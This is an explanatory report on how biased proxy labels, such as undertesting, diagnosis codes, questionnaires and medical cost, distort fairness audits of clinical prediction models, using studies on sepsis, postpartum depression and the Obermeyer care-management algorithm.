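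Black patients are sometimes tested more than White patients. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) studied 15,601 intensive-care patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV. Black patients had slightly higher odds than White patients of a lactate test on the first day (odds ratio 1.19, 95 per cent interval 1.06 to 1.34). Women had about 6 per cent fewer lactate measurements than men over their stay. The result for Black patients is good evidence against racial undertesting for lactate once clinicians have recognised sepsis. It can't rule out undertesting earlier, because patients who were never tested for infection may not have entered the study.

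The best measurements come from UK Biobank, which tested the blood of all its volunteers at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a need. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares those results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of the people whose blood values were in the range for diabetes, 19 per cent had no diagnosis or treatment on record, as did 32 per cent of those in the range for chronic kidney disease and 62 per cent of those in the range for anaemia. Among participants in the diabetes range, 99 per cent of those whose own doctor had ordered the relevant test in the previous year had a record of diabetes, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Doctors may have ordered many of these tests to monitor diabetes they had already diagnosed, so the difference doesn't show that testing produced the records.

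Anaemia records were more complete for groups one might expect doctors to overlook. They showed anaemia in 57 per cent of the non-white participants in the anaemia range and 36 per cent of the white ones. If anaemia were equally common in both groups, this difference alone would give a label ratio of about 1.6.

Some abnormal blood results are temporary, so a single one is not a diagnosis. When researchers measured participants again a few years later, only 26 per cent of those who still had no record of anaemia were still in the anaemia range. The 62 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how much lasting anaemia the records missed. Records can also miss anaemia after a patient has been tested. Only 38 per cent of previously unrecorded participants in the anaemia range had a diagnosis or treatment on record within a year of a first abnormal result from their own doctor. For labels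 based on diagnosis codes, the formula therefore needs another factor for whether anyone entered the code.

Jeong and colleagues trained models to choose which 10 per cent of undiagnosed people to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 per cent fewer people with disease-range values than models trained on blood results. Among the anaemia models, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who already had low haemoglobin. The record-matching model above is an extreme case of this, because missing the people whom doctors missed gives it the best score against the records.

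### Label errors and small groups

Label errors can also distort comparisons when they are equally common in every group. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) took data on income, employment, public health coverage, credit and online comments, treated the existing labels as correct, and randomly reversed up to 30 per cent of them. Some experiments altered only the test labels and kept the model fixed, while others altered the training labels and kept the test data fixed.

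In both cases, calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest. Other measures, such as false positive rates, followed the same pattern when the test labels were wrong. On one income data set, errors in 10 per cent of the test labels changed the calibration error by at least 20 per cent. Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels didn't solve the problem. In an experiment with images, they kept calibration stable for the majority group until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority group, which made up 30 per cent of the data, was sensitive even to low error rates.

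Auditors should therefore be especially cautious about results for small groups, but they can't apply these percentages directly to undertesting. Adebayo and colleagues reversed labels in both directions, whereas undertesting only causes ill patients to be recorded as healthy. When a disease is rare, a few such errors have a large effect on the label ratio. If 5 per cent of each group is ill and clinicians miss half the cases in group B but none in A, only 2.5 per cent of B's labels are wrong, yet the ratio falls from 1 to 0.50.

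### Recovering the missing labels

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, try to estimate the true state of untested patients. Their method is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between filling in missing values and refitting a model to them. It starts with a model of illness trained only on tested patients and a separate model that estimates each patient's chance of being tested, t, from their features and group. It then repeats two steps until the results settle:

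1. Give every patient a working label Q. For tested patients this is the test result, and for untested patients it is the model's current estimate of their probability of illness.
2. Retrain the illness model, whose estimates are p, to minimise L(Q, p) + Q × L(Y, p × t), where L is a penalty that grows as an estimate moves away from its label.

The first term keeps the estimates close to the working labels. The second uses the formula Y = Y* × T, since a patient's chance of having a positive record should be the chance of being ill times the chance of being tested. For an untested patient, this term lowers the estimated chance of illness, and lowers it more if clinicians usually test similar patients. If they almost never do, the missing diagnosis is weak evidence of health and the estimate barely changes.

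The main simulation resembles the unequal-illness example, with one group half as likely to be ill and twice as likely to be tested. The median AUC was 0.657 when untested patients were treated as healthy and 0.787 with the new method. Training only on tested patients gave a higher median, 0.815, but was less dependable. Its worst AUC across different versions of the disease was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method. The new method also had the smallest median gap between the groups' ROC curves, which plot true positive rates against false positive rates at every threshold.

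Chang and Wiens then used the records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis. About 90 per cent had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded labels as true and simulated biased testing. The new method had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 achieved with the true labels. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between groups, though one of them ranked patients worse than chance.

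The method needs strong assumptions. The test must be accurate, and every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving it. The recorded features must also include everything that affects the risk of illness, so that patients with the same features have the same risk whatever their group. If clinicians respond to signs of illness missing from the data, such as how unwell a patient looks, their good judgement can look like bias.

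Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that hidden information can badly mislead a model. They trained three models to predict who would need a stent or bypass, using electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients, but among untested patients they predicted major cardiac events within 30 days worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.381 to 0.478.

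The likely reason is that doctors catheterise a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model trained on those patients learns to predict higher risk from it. In the researchers' simulation, weights based only on the model's inputs did not prevent this reversal, but weights that included the hidden information did.

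Without assumptions about how clinicians choose whom to test, the data give only a range of possible answers. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, derive such ranges for the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The equal-illness example shows how wide such ranges can be. In group B, clinicians tested 400 people and found 80 ill, but any number of the other 600 could also be ill, so the true base rate is between 8 and 68 per cent. In group A it is between 16 and 36 per cent, so the true ratio of group B's base rate to group A's could be anywhere from 0.22 to 4.25.

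Under the modest assumption that untested patients are no more likely to be ill than tested patients in the same group, neither base rate can exceed 20 per cent, and the range narrows to between 0.40 and 1.25. Some conclusions hold without this assumption. Liu and colleagues show that when the data rule out a model as an efficient compromise, one can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no further from demographic parity, whatever the missing labels are. Constructing such an alternative resembles the third step of a disparate impact case, in which the complainant identifies a less discriminatory alternative.

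### What an auditor can check

An auditor can begin by comparing testing rates between groups, first for all patients and then for patients with similar symptoms and severity. Both comparisons are needed because matching can change the result. In the Boston data, it removed most of the gap in blood count testing and reversed the gap in troponin testing.

The yield, the share of tests that come back positive, can show whether the recorded base rates are plausible. In the equal-illness example, the yield is 20 per cent in both groups, which suggests that the label ratio of 0.50 comes from differences in testing. In the unequal-illness example, the yield is 10 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B, a difference that cannot be seen from the ratio of 1.0.

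Yields are harder to interpret when clinicians choose whom to test. A higher yield in one group may mean that clinicians wait for stronger signs of illness before testing its members, but it can also occur when they apply the same rule to everyone. If they test everyone with a risk above 10 per cent, and those tested have an average risk of 15 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B, the yields will differ widely. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens recommend threshold tests, which are statistical methods that estimate the level of risk at which clinicians start testing each group.

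An auditor can check untested patients directly by using outcomes that need no test, such as death. In the ECG study's emergency data, untested visits were followed by 8,362 major cardiac events within 30 days and catheterised visits by 1,210, so an audit of catheterised patients alone would have missed most of these events. Such outcomes are imperfect substitutes for a diagnosis because many missed illnesses never cause a serious event, some events have other causes, and treatment prevents some deaths among diagnosed patients.

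If the test is cheap and safe, a hospital could offer it to a random sample of patients clinicians did not test. In both examples, about 20 of every 100 such patients in group B would turn out to be ill.

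## Postpartum depression: two labels for one illness give opposite ratios

A short questionnaire can screen for depression after childbirth, and it is cheap and safe enough to offer to everyone. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles has routinely given one to patients after a live birth since 2017. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) used the answers of 19,430 patients to train models that predict who will screen positive. *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (Park, Hu and colleagues, 2021) trained models for the same illness on diagnoses in insurance records. Different groups of women appear more likely to be depressed in the two data sets.

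Park and colleagues began with 573,634 women on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, who gave birth between 2014 and 2018. After they adjusted for other risk factors, White women's odds of recognised postpartum depression were 2.06 times those of Black women (95 per cent interval 2.02 to 2.10).

At Cedars-Sinai, a patient screened positive if she reported thoughts of suicide or reached a cut-off score. The cut-off was 5 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a general depression questionnaire, and 8 out of 30 on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS), which replaced the PHQ-9 in February 2022. The odds of screening positive were 1.47 times as high for patients from racial and ethnic minorities as for non-Hispanic White patients on the PHQ-9, and 1.38 times as high on the EPDS.

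| | Park and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Diagnosis in Medicaid claims | Positive questionnaire within nine days of birth |
| Groups compared | Black and White women | Minority and non-Hispanic White patients |
| Higher odds of a positive label | White women (2.06) | Minority patients (1.47 and 1.38) |
| Flag rates, original models | Ratio of 0.31 | Gap of +23.8 points |
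| Flag rates after reweighing | Ratio of 0.79 | Gap of +2.2 points |
| Difference in true positive rates, original models | −0.19 | +0.18 |
| Difference in true positive rates after reweighing | +0.02 | −0.02 |

A positive difference means a higher rate for Black or minority patients. Wong and colleagues report false negative rates, so the signs in the last two rows are the opposite of theirs. Their figures are averages over three kinds of model and both questionnaires, while Park's are for logistic regression.

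The women in the two studies also differed in income, region and ethnic background, so the label may not explain the whole reversal. Data from Cedars-Sinai alone are better evidence. Non-Hispanic White patients there were less likely than minority patients to screen positive, but more likely than Asian, Black or Hispanic patients to have been prescribed psychiatric drugs before delivery. A model trained to predict prescriptions at this hospital might well have ranked the groups in the opposite order. Some of those White patients may have scored low on the screen because their treatment was working, in which case their scores would understate their need for care.

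### How reweighing works

Both teams tried to make their models fairer by reweighing the training data, a method that Kamiran and Calders (2011) describe in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. It leaves every label as it is and changes how much each record counts:

1. For each combination of group and label, multiply the group's share of the data by the label's share. This is the share of records the combination would have if group and label were independent.
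2. Divide by the share it actually has. The result is the weight for every record in that combination.
3. Train the model on the weighted records.

Weight = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g and Y = y)

Suppose there are 1,000 White and 1,000 Black women. In the claims data, 120 White women and 60 Black women have a diagnosis of depression. In the screening data, 60 White women and 120 Black women screen positive for it.

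| Group and label | Women in claims | Weight | Weighted count | Women in screening data | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, depressed | 120 | 0.75 | 90 | 60 | 1.50 | 90 |
| White, not depressed | 880 | 1.03 | 910 | 940 | 0.97 | 910 |
| Black, depressed | 60 | 1.50 | 90 | 120 | 0.75 | 90 |
| Black, not depressed | 940 | 0.97 | 910 | 880 | 1.03 | 910 |

In the claims, half the women are White and 9 per cent of all women have the diagnosis, so depressed White women should be 4.5 per cent of the data. They are 6 per cent, which gives a weight of 0.75. After weighting, both groups have a depression rate of 9 per cent in either data set.

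A depressed Black woman counts twice as much as a depressed White woman in the claims data and half as much in the screening data. The formula is the same in both cases and does not depend on whether the labels are correct.

Kamiran and Calders explicitly assumed that the recorded difference comes from the labelling. In one of their examples, each researcher surveys the hospitals of one region and answers questions such as "Is the patient anxious?" If the researcher in Eindhoven sees anxiety more readily than the others, a model trained on the survey will learn that patients in Eindhoven are anxious. Uneven labelling is a plausible explanation for the gap in the Medicaid claims, but less so for a gap in a questionnaire that the patients answered themselves.

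Reweighing doesn't guarantee equal flag rates, because it affects only the training data. Afterwards, a woman's group no longer predicts depression by itself, but other features that differ between groups still can. Deleting race from the inputs has the same limit, which Kamiran and Calders call the redlining effect.

### What reweighing changed in each study

An odds ratio of 2.06 corresponds to a label ratio of roughly 0.5 if no more than about 15 per cent of the women had a diagnosis. A model with equal error rates would then have a prediction ratio between 0.5 and 1. The original logistic model's ratio was 0.31, so it exaggerated the difference already in the claims. Among women with a diagnosis, its detection rate was also 19 percentage points lower for Black women, which would be a fault even if every label were correct.

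Reweighing removed that fault. The new ratio of 0.79 could occur with equal error rates, so it doesn't necessarily mean the model flagged Black women more often than the claims supported.

Dropping race from the inputs gave a ratio of 0.61 and a difference in true positive rates of −0.05. For the models that predicted use of mental health services, it gave 0.63 and −0.04. Reweighing gave 0.85 and −0.02 for service use, according to the review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022). Park and colleagues conclude that dropping race was worse than reweighing. The two methods were close on true positive rates, and most of reweighing's advantage was in the flag rates. Whether the difference in flag rates is an advantage depends on whether the extra Black women flagged by reweighing were depressed without a diagnosis, which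 the claims data can't show.

Some indirect evidence suggests that they were. Among women the original models placed at similarly high risk, Black women were in worse health than White women, according to a trade press report, Baxter's *IBM examines best methods to reduce bias around AI in healthcare*. But general health is only loosely related to depression.

The models at Cedars-Sinai also exaggerated a difference, this time toward flagging minority patients. An odds ratio of 1.47 can't produce a gap of more than about 10 percentage points between two rates, however common the outcome is, yet the models flagged minority patients 23.8 points more often on average. This is probably because the models were weak, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.64, and used race as an input. With little else to separate patients, a modest increase in estimated risk based on race could move many minority patients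 across the threshold.

The models therefore found more of the minority patients who screened positive, but they also raised more false alarms. Flag rates differed by more than true positive rates did, and different base rates can explain only about 2 or 3 points of the gap in flag rates, so the false positive rate must also have been at least 20 points higher for minority patients.

Reweighing nearly eliminated both differences and lowered AUC by 0.004 to 0.026. White patients were among the least likely to screen positive, so the method gave more weight to White patients who did. Wong and colleagues warn that this may restore the old bias against minority patients, who are no longer more likely to be identified.

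The error rates alone don't justify this warning. The reweighed models come close to equal opportunity, and a later study of the same screening programme, *Computer adaptive testing strategies for the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS)*, uses equal false negative rates as its test of fairness. The original models fail that test by 18 points. They are preferable only if the questionnaire misses more illness in minority patients, or if those patients should be given an advantage in screening because they are less likely to get care later.

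There is evidence for the second belief. Haight, Daw and colleagues (2024), in *Racial And Ethnic Inequities In Postpartum Depressive Symptoms, Diagnosis, And Care*, surveyed 4,542 people who gave birth in 2020 in six US states and New York City. Among those with symptoms of depression, 67.4 per cent of White respondents received some mental health care in the following year, compared with 37.1 per cent of Black respondents. But flagging more people may not close that gap if the obstacles come later, and Wong and colleagues note that services after a positive screen may be limited.

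Reviews have tended to record such results simply as successes. Huang and colleagues found that all eight studies that tried to reduce racial bias succeeded on metrics the researchers had chosen. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models* would also count as a success by this standard, even though it expresses doubt that reweighing helped.

### The case for a parity target

The argument for demographic parity is strongest when the label records access to care. Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, linked a survey of new mothers in Michigan to their Medicaid claims for births from 2016 to 2020. They kept only the 1,216 women who had reported depression during pregnancy or symptoms after it. After weighting, 44.5 per cent of the White women and 27.2 per cent of the Black women had a mood or anxiety disorder diagnosis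 in their claims. The gap did not shrink over the five years, although professional bodies had begun to recommend universal screening.

If depression were equally common in both groups, that difference in diagnosis alone would give a label ratio of about 0.61. A model that reproduced the claims perfectly would have the same prediction ratio and, like the record-matching model in the last section, would appear to satisfy equalised odds.

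In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call metrics of this kind, such as equalised odds and equal opportunity, bias-preserving, because a model that copies the recorded labels exactly always satisfies them. Such a model doesn't automatically satisfy a bias-transforming metric. For example, it fails demographic parity whenever the recorded rates differ between groups.

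Wachter and colleagues' main example is the algorithm that assigned school grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It adjusted grades to match each school's past results, which raised them at small private schools and lowered them at large state schools, where more pupils were poor or from ethnic minorities. This harm resulted from the algorithm working as its designers intended. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims to change such patterns as well as prevent new discrimination, and they recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about individuals.

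A third postpartum depression model shows what a bias-preserving audit can miss. In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) checked a model that an academic medical centre planned to use in offering patients education, social work referrals and lifestyle advice. Its label came from diagnosis codes and clinicians' notes. The team compared non-White patients with White patients at a threshold of 0.3, both in two years of the centre's records and in data from a wider research network.

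| Data | Label ratio | Prediction ratio | Difference in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical centre, 2019 | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| Medical centre, 2020 | 0.64 | 0.60 | +0.01 |
| Research network, 2014 to 2018 | 1.01 | 0.93 | −0.07 |

The model was very accurate against these labels, with an AUC of at least 0.94, so its prediction ratio stayed close to the label ratio. It passed every test based on error rates or predictive values in all three data sets. But in 2019 it flagged non-White patients 40 per cent as often as White patients. If clinicians at the centre were missing depression in non-White patients, using the model would have directed help away from them, and the error rates would not have revealed the problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

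A parity target would have revealed the problem. It also has a practical advantage for an illness like this one, because a false positive leads to a conversation or a leaflet, while a false negative can leave a dangerous condition untreated. If the evidence on true illness is poor but suggests that the groups have similar rates, flagging them at equal rates seems a better guess than relying on records known to be incomplete.

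Liu and colleagues tried three versions of reweighing on the 2019 data, and none reached the target. The ratio rose only from 0.40 to between 0.47 and 0.50, while the true positive rate for all patients fell from 0.95 to between 0.66 and 0.72. Since the AUC did not fall, a lower threshold might have recovered much of this loss. Retraining without race gave a ratio of 0.49 and kept the true positive rate at 0.94, so the researchers chose that method. Reviewers at the health system also preferred it, because they doubted that clinicians would know what to do if race were listed as a reason for a high score.

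A correction that suits one hospital's records may be unnecessary in another's. In the research network, where the label ratio was already about 1, one version of reweighing raised the prediction ratio from 0.93 to 1.35.

### If need is higher in the under-diagnosed group

A ratio of 1 fully corrects the records only if the illness is equally common in both groups. In Haight and colleagues' survey, 16.0 per cent of Black respondents and 10.9 per cent of White respondents had symptoms of depression two to six months after giving birth, a ratio of 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant, but Haight and colleagues also cite a 2018 national survey that found a similar difference, 18 per cent against 11 per cent.

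A model that flagged 130 of every 1,000 women in each group would show perfect parity in the audit. At those rates of 16.0 and 10.9 per cent, 160 of the 1,000 Black women and 109 of the 1,000 White women would have symptoms. Even if the model chose as well as possible, it would miss 30 of the Black women with symptoms, while flagging all 109 White women with symptoms and 21 without.

Dividing the prediction ratio by the true ratio of illness gives the number of flags per ill person in one group relative to the other. The next table shows the result for the ratios in Park's study and for full parity, under three assumptions about how common depression is in Black women relative to White women.

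| Prediction ratio | Half as common (as in the claims) | Equally common | 1.47 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (original model) | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.61 (race removed) | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0.79 (reweighed) | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 (parity) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

If the survey is right, the reweighed model still produces only about half as many flags per depressed Black woman as per depressed White woman, even though its ratio is just short of the four-fifths threshold. Full parity, a ratio of 1, would raise this to about two-thirds. A model that flagged each group in proportion to its depression rate in the survey would have a ratio of 1.47, and an audit that accepts only 0.80 to 1.25 would fail it for flagging Black women too often.

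The same evidence therefore supports both the strongest argument for parity and the strongest argument against it. If we distrust the claims data because surveys find more depression among Black women than clinicians record, we also have a reason to aim for a ratio above 1. Parity is a compromise between the two data sources, and it is easiest to defend when there is no good outside estimate of need.

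A single target for all minority patients would be even cruder. In the same survey, only 9.1 per cent of Hispanic respondents had symptoms, a lower share than among White respondents, so parity would give them slightly more flags per ill person. But only 37.2 per cent of Hispanic respondents with symptoms received care, a much lower share than among White respondents with symptoms.

The surveys don't fully explain the claims data. If depression is 1.47 times as common in Black women as in White women, and clinicians record it 0.61 times as often in Black women with depression as in White women with depression, the label ratio should be about 0.90. The odds ratio in Park's study implies a label ratio nearer 0.5. The two surveys used different definitions and covered different populations, and some White women may have had a diagnosis in their claims but no symptoms when surveyed. The illness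 ratio among women on Medicaid may also be smaller than 1.47, or clinicians in other states may miss more cases than those in Michigan.

More screening may not settle the matter either, because many of the missed diagnoses seem to occur after screening. Ryckman, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis*, studied 79,992 deliveries in an Indiana health system that screened 90 per cent of patients. Compared with White women, Black women had 1.23 times the odds of being screened but 0.60 times the odds of being diagnosed. For Asian women, the figures were 1.31 and 0.16. These comparisons don't account for screening scores, so they can't show how many of the women without a diagnosis were ill. But they make it unlikely that a lack of screening explains the difference in diagnosis.

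### How far to trust the questionnaires

A screening score does not depend on a clinician's judgement, but it is still a proxy label. Cedars-Sinai set its cut-offs lower than researchers do, to miss fewer patients, and many who reach them will have mild symptoms. The hospital's patients also answered the EPDS, which covers the previous seven days, within nine days of giving birth, when brief low mood is common and some depression has yet to begin. A model that predicts these answers may be poor at predicting who will be depressed three months later.

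The answers may also mean different things in different groups. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women in cities reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. The researchers in those studies recommended lower cut-offs for them. If the same pattern holds here, the odds ratios of 1.47 and 1.38 understate the difference in illness, at least for Black patients, and the warning about reweighing is more persuasive. Patients may also answer less openly when relatives are in the room, or soon after an emergency caesarean.

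A recent review, *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality*, describes a study in which the EPDS measured the same three dimensions (depression, anxiety and loss of pleasure) across racial and ethnic groups. This result doesn't establish that a score of 8 indicates the same severity in every group.

The surveys have a similar weakness. Haight and colleagues used a modified version of the two-question PHQ-2 and cite a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 86 per cent for it in new mothers. At that specificity, 14 per cent of women without depression would screen positive, which is more than the 10.9 per cent of White respondents who did. So those accuracy figures can't hold for this survey, and we can't use them to convert symptom rates into illness rates. The ratio of 1.47 could be too high or too low.

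Diagnostic interviews with a random sample of each group would give a firmer answer. If clinicians interviewed 1,000 Black and 1,000 White women and found depression in 16 and 11 per cent respectively, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 8 percentage points. That would be enough to reject equal need, but not to set an exact target. Hospitals rely on questionnaires because each interview takes a lot of a licensed mental health professional's time.

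## A care programme that used cost to measure need

Interviews are expensive, but an insurer already knows what each patient costs. Many US health systems use this figure to decide who gets a place in care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems rank patients with commercial software. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

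In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used scores. Outsiders can rarely see how such products work, but these researchers had the score's inputs, its predictions and the quantity its developer had trained it to predict. That quantity was a patient's total medical spending in the following year, a proxy label for need.

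The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. They included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. Each patient received a new score every year, which gave 11,929 yearly scores for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it sent information to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

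### A ratio well above 0.80

Black patients accounted for 17.7 per cent of yearly scores above the 97th percentile and 11.9 per cent of all yearly scores. The hospital therefore selected about 4.5 per cent of Black patients and 2.8 per cent of White patients in a given year, a Black-to-White ratio of 1.59, or 1.54 if each patient is counted once. Selection brought extra care, so discrimination against Black patients should have produced a low ratio, but both figures are well above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths test.

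A ratio of 1.59 falls outside the two-sided range of 0.80 to 1.25, but this wrongly implies that the score favoured Black patients. To bring the ratio down to 1.25, the hospital would have had to cut the Black share of selected patients to 14.5 per cent, taking away about 100 of the roughly 530 places that Black patients received under the score over the three years.

Two other checks were also reassuring. Race was not an input to the score, which used age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs. The score was well calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

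### Illness at equal score

Obermeyer and colleagues found the harm by comparing the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers used earlier trials and cohort studies to calculate that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6 per cent for blood pressure and 30 per cent for HbA1c.

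Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Black patients tended to receive lower scores. That is true only in comparison with equally ill White patients. On average, Black patients' scores were slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th for White patients.

The averages for the whole sample show how this can happen:

| Yearly average | White patients | Black patients | Ratio, Black to White |
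|---|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Medical spending | $7,540 | $8,442 | 1.12 |
| Spending per active condition | $6,283 | $4,443 | 0.71 |

Black patients had 58 per cent more illness but cost only 12 per cent more. The last row crudely divides one average by another, but a direct comparison of patients with the same number of conditions also found that Black patients cost less, by $1,801 per year. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

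All three reassuring results follow from these figures. The prediction ratio was above 1 because Black patients were ill enough to cost more on average, even though the health system spent less on them at a given level of illness. Calibration compared the score with later spending, which reflected the care Black patients had not received. Leaving race out of the inputs did not change the target, which was still cost. Even a perfect forecast of next year's costs would rank a patient who struggles to get care below an equally ill patient who gets it easily.

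A rough adjustment for illness could also have missed the problem. The automatic cut-off applies to the sickest few per cent, and two groups can differ far more in their share of very ill patients than in their average number of conditions. The prediction ratio of 1.59 is almost equal to the ratio of average illness, 1.58, so an auditor who divided one by the other would wrongly conclude that the hospital selected both groups in proportion to need.

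An auditor with only the scores and the bills could not have found the harm, because finding it requires a measure of health other than cost. The measures that Obermeyer and colleagues used depended on recorded diagnoses and ordered tests, so if clinicians were less likely to diagnose Black patients, the true gap in illness between Black and white patients with equal scores was probably wider than one condition.

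The difference in spending extends beyond one hospital. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* compares nearly two million Medicaid enrollees in three states in 2016. Black enrollees had lower spending but made many more emergency visits, and these differences remained among patients of the same health professionals. Despite the lower spending, Black enrollees had higher rates of preventive screening.

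*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) found the same pattern in a nationally representative survey. Among the tenth of patients with the highest costs, Black patients were in worse health than White patients, and models trained to predict high costs reproduced this gap.

### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. All three excluded race and differed only in the label they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. The last two columns of this table are based on the assumption that the test data had the same racial mix as the full sample.

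| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% | Prediction ratio | Within 0.80 to 1.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% | 1.21 | Yes |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% | 1.96 | No |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% | 2.69 | No |

Only the model trained on total cost meets the two-sided threshold, and it finds the least illness. Training on chronic conditions instead nearly doubles the Black share of patients selected and raises the share of illness found from 10.5 to 14.8 per cent. However, the selected patients then account for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme exists to save money.

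Saving money was a reasonable aim, and Obermeyer and colleagues concede that it made cost a defensible label. But they point out that care management doesn't reduce every kind of cost. It works mainly by preventing medical crises, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. If the purpose is to save money, avoidable cost is a better target than total cost, and using it also selects more Black patients.

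The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers, starting at the cut-off, replaced healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, and the higher share corresponds to a prediction ratio of about 6.4.

This figure is a poor target for a real programme. The simulation used patients' actual illness, which a model has to predict, and it only replaced White patients with Black patients, so a very ill White patient with a low score never gained a place. The 26.7 per cent from the retrained model is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve with the data it has.

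Some developers have no label to train a model on except cost. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to show that, in such cases, leaving out some predictors can make a model both more accurate about health and more equitable. This is probably because some predictors are related to spending but not to illness. For example, if living near a specialist clinic raises a patient's bills, including distance to the clinic would improve the cost forecast but worsen the ranking of patients by need.

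The cost label is hard to correct statistically. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) treats high cost as a noisy indicator of high illness in a synthetic version of the same data. The indicator's false positive and false negative rates differed substantially between patients who were in the programme and those who were not, so a single correction estimated from everyone would be wrong for both groups.

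### The developer's reply

Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the developer, but press reports identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The company responded quite differently in public and in private. In *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Morse quotes a company statement calling the researchers' conclusions "misleading". Optum said the researchers had validated the model as highly predictive of cost, and that cost was only one of many things a health system should consider, along with a doctor's knowledge of the patient.

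The claim about cost is correct but doesn't answer the criticism. The hospital's data give little support to the claim about doctors, which would answer it. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3 per cent of the sample, with those whom several simulated methods would have chosen for the same number of places.

| How patients join the programme | Black share | Share of all active conditions |
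|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The difference between 19.2 and 18.3 per cent could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). The patients actually enrolled were also no sicker than those picked by random choice. The doctors may not be at fault, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules. But a hospital could not have relied on the enrolment stage to correct the score.

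The developer privately repeated the analysis on its own national data of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The index may have been trained partly on the same conditions used to test it, so the improvement on other measures of health could be smaller.

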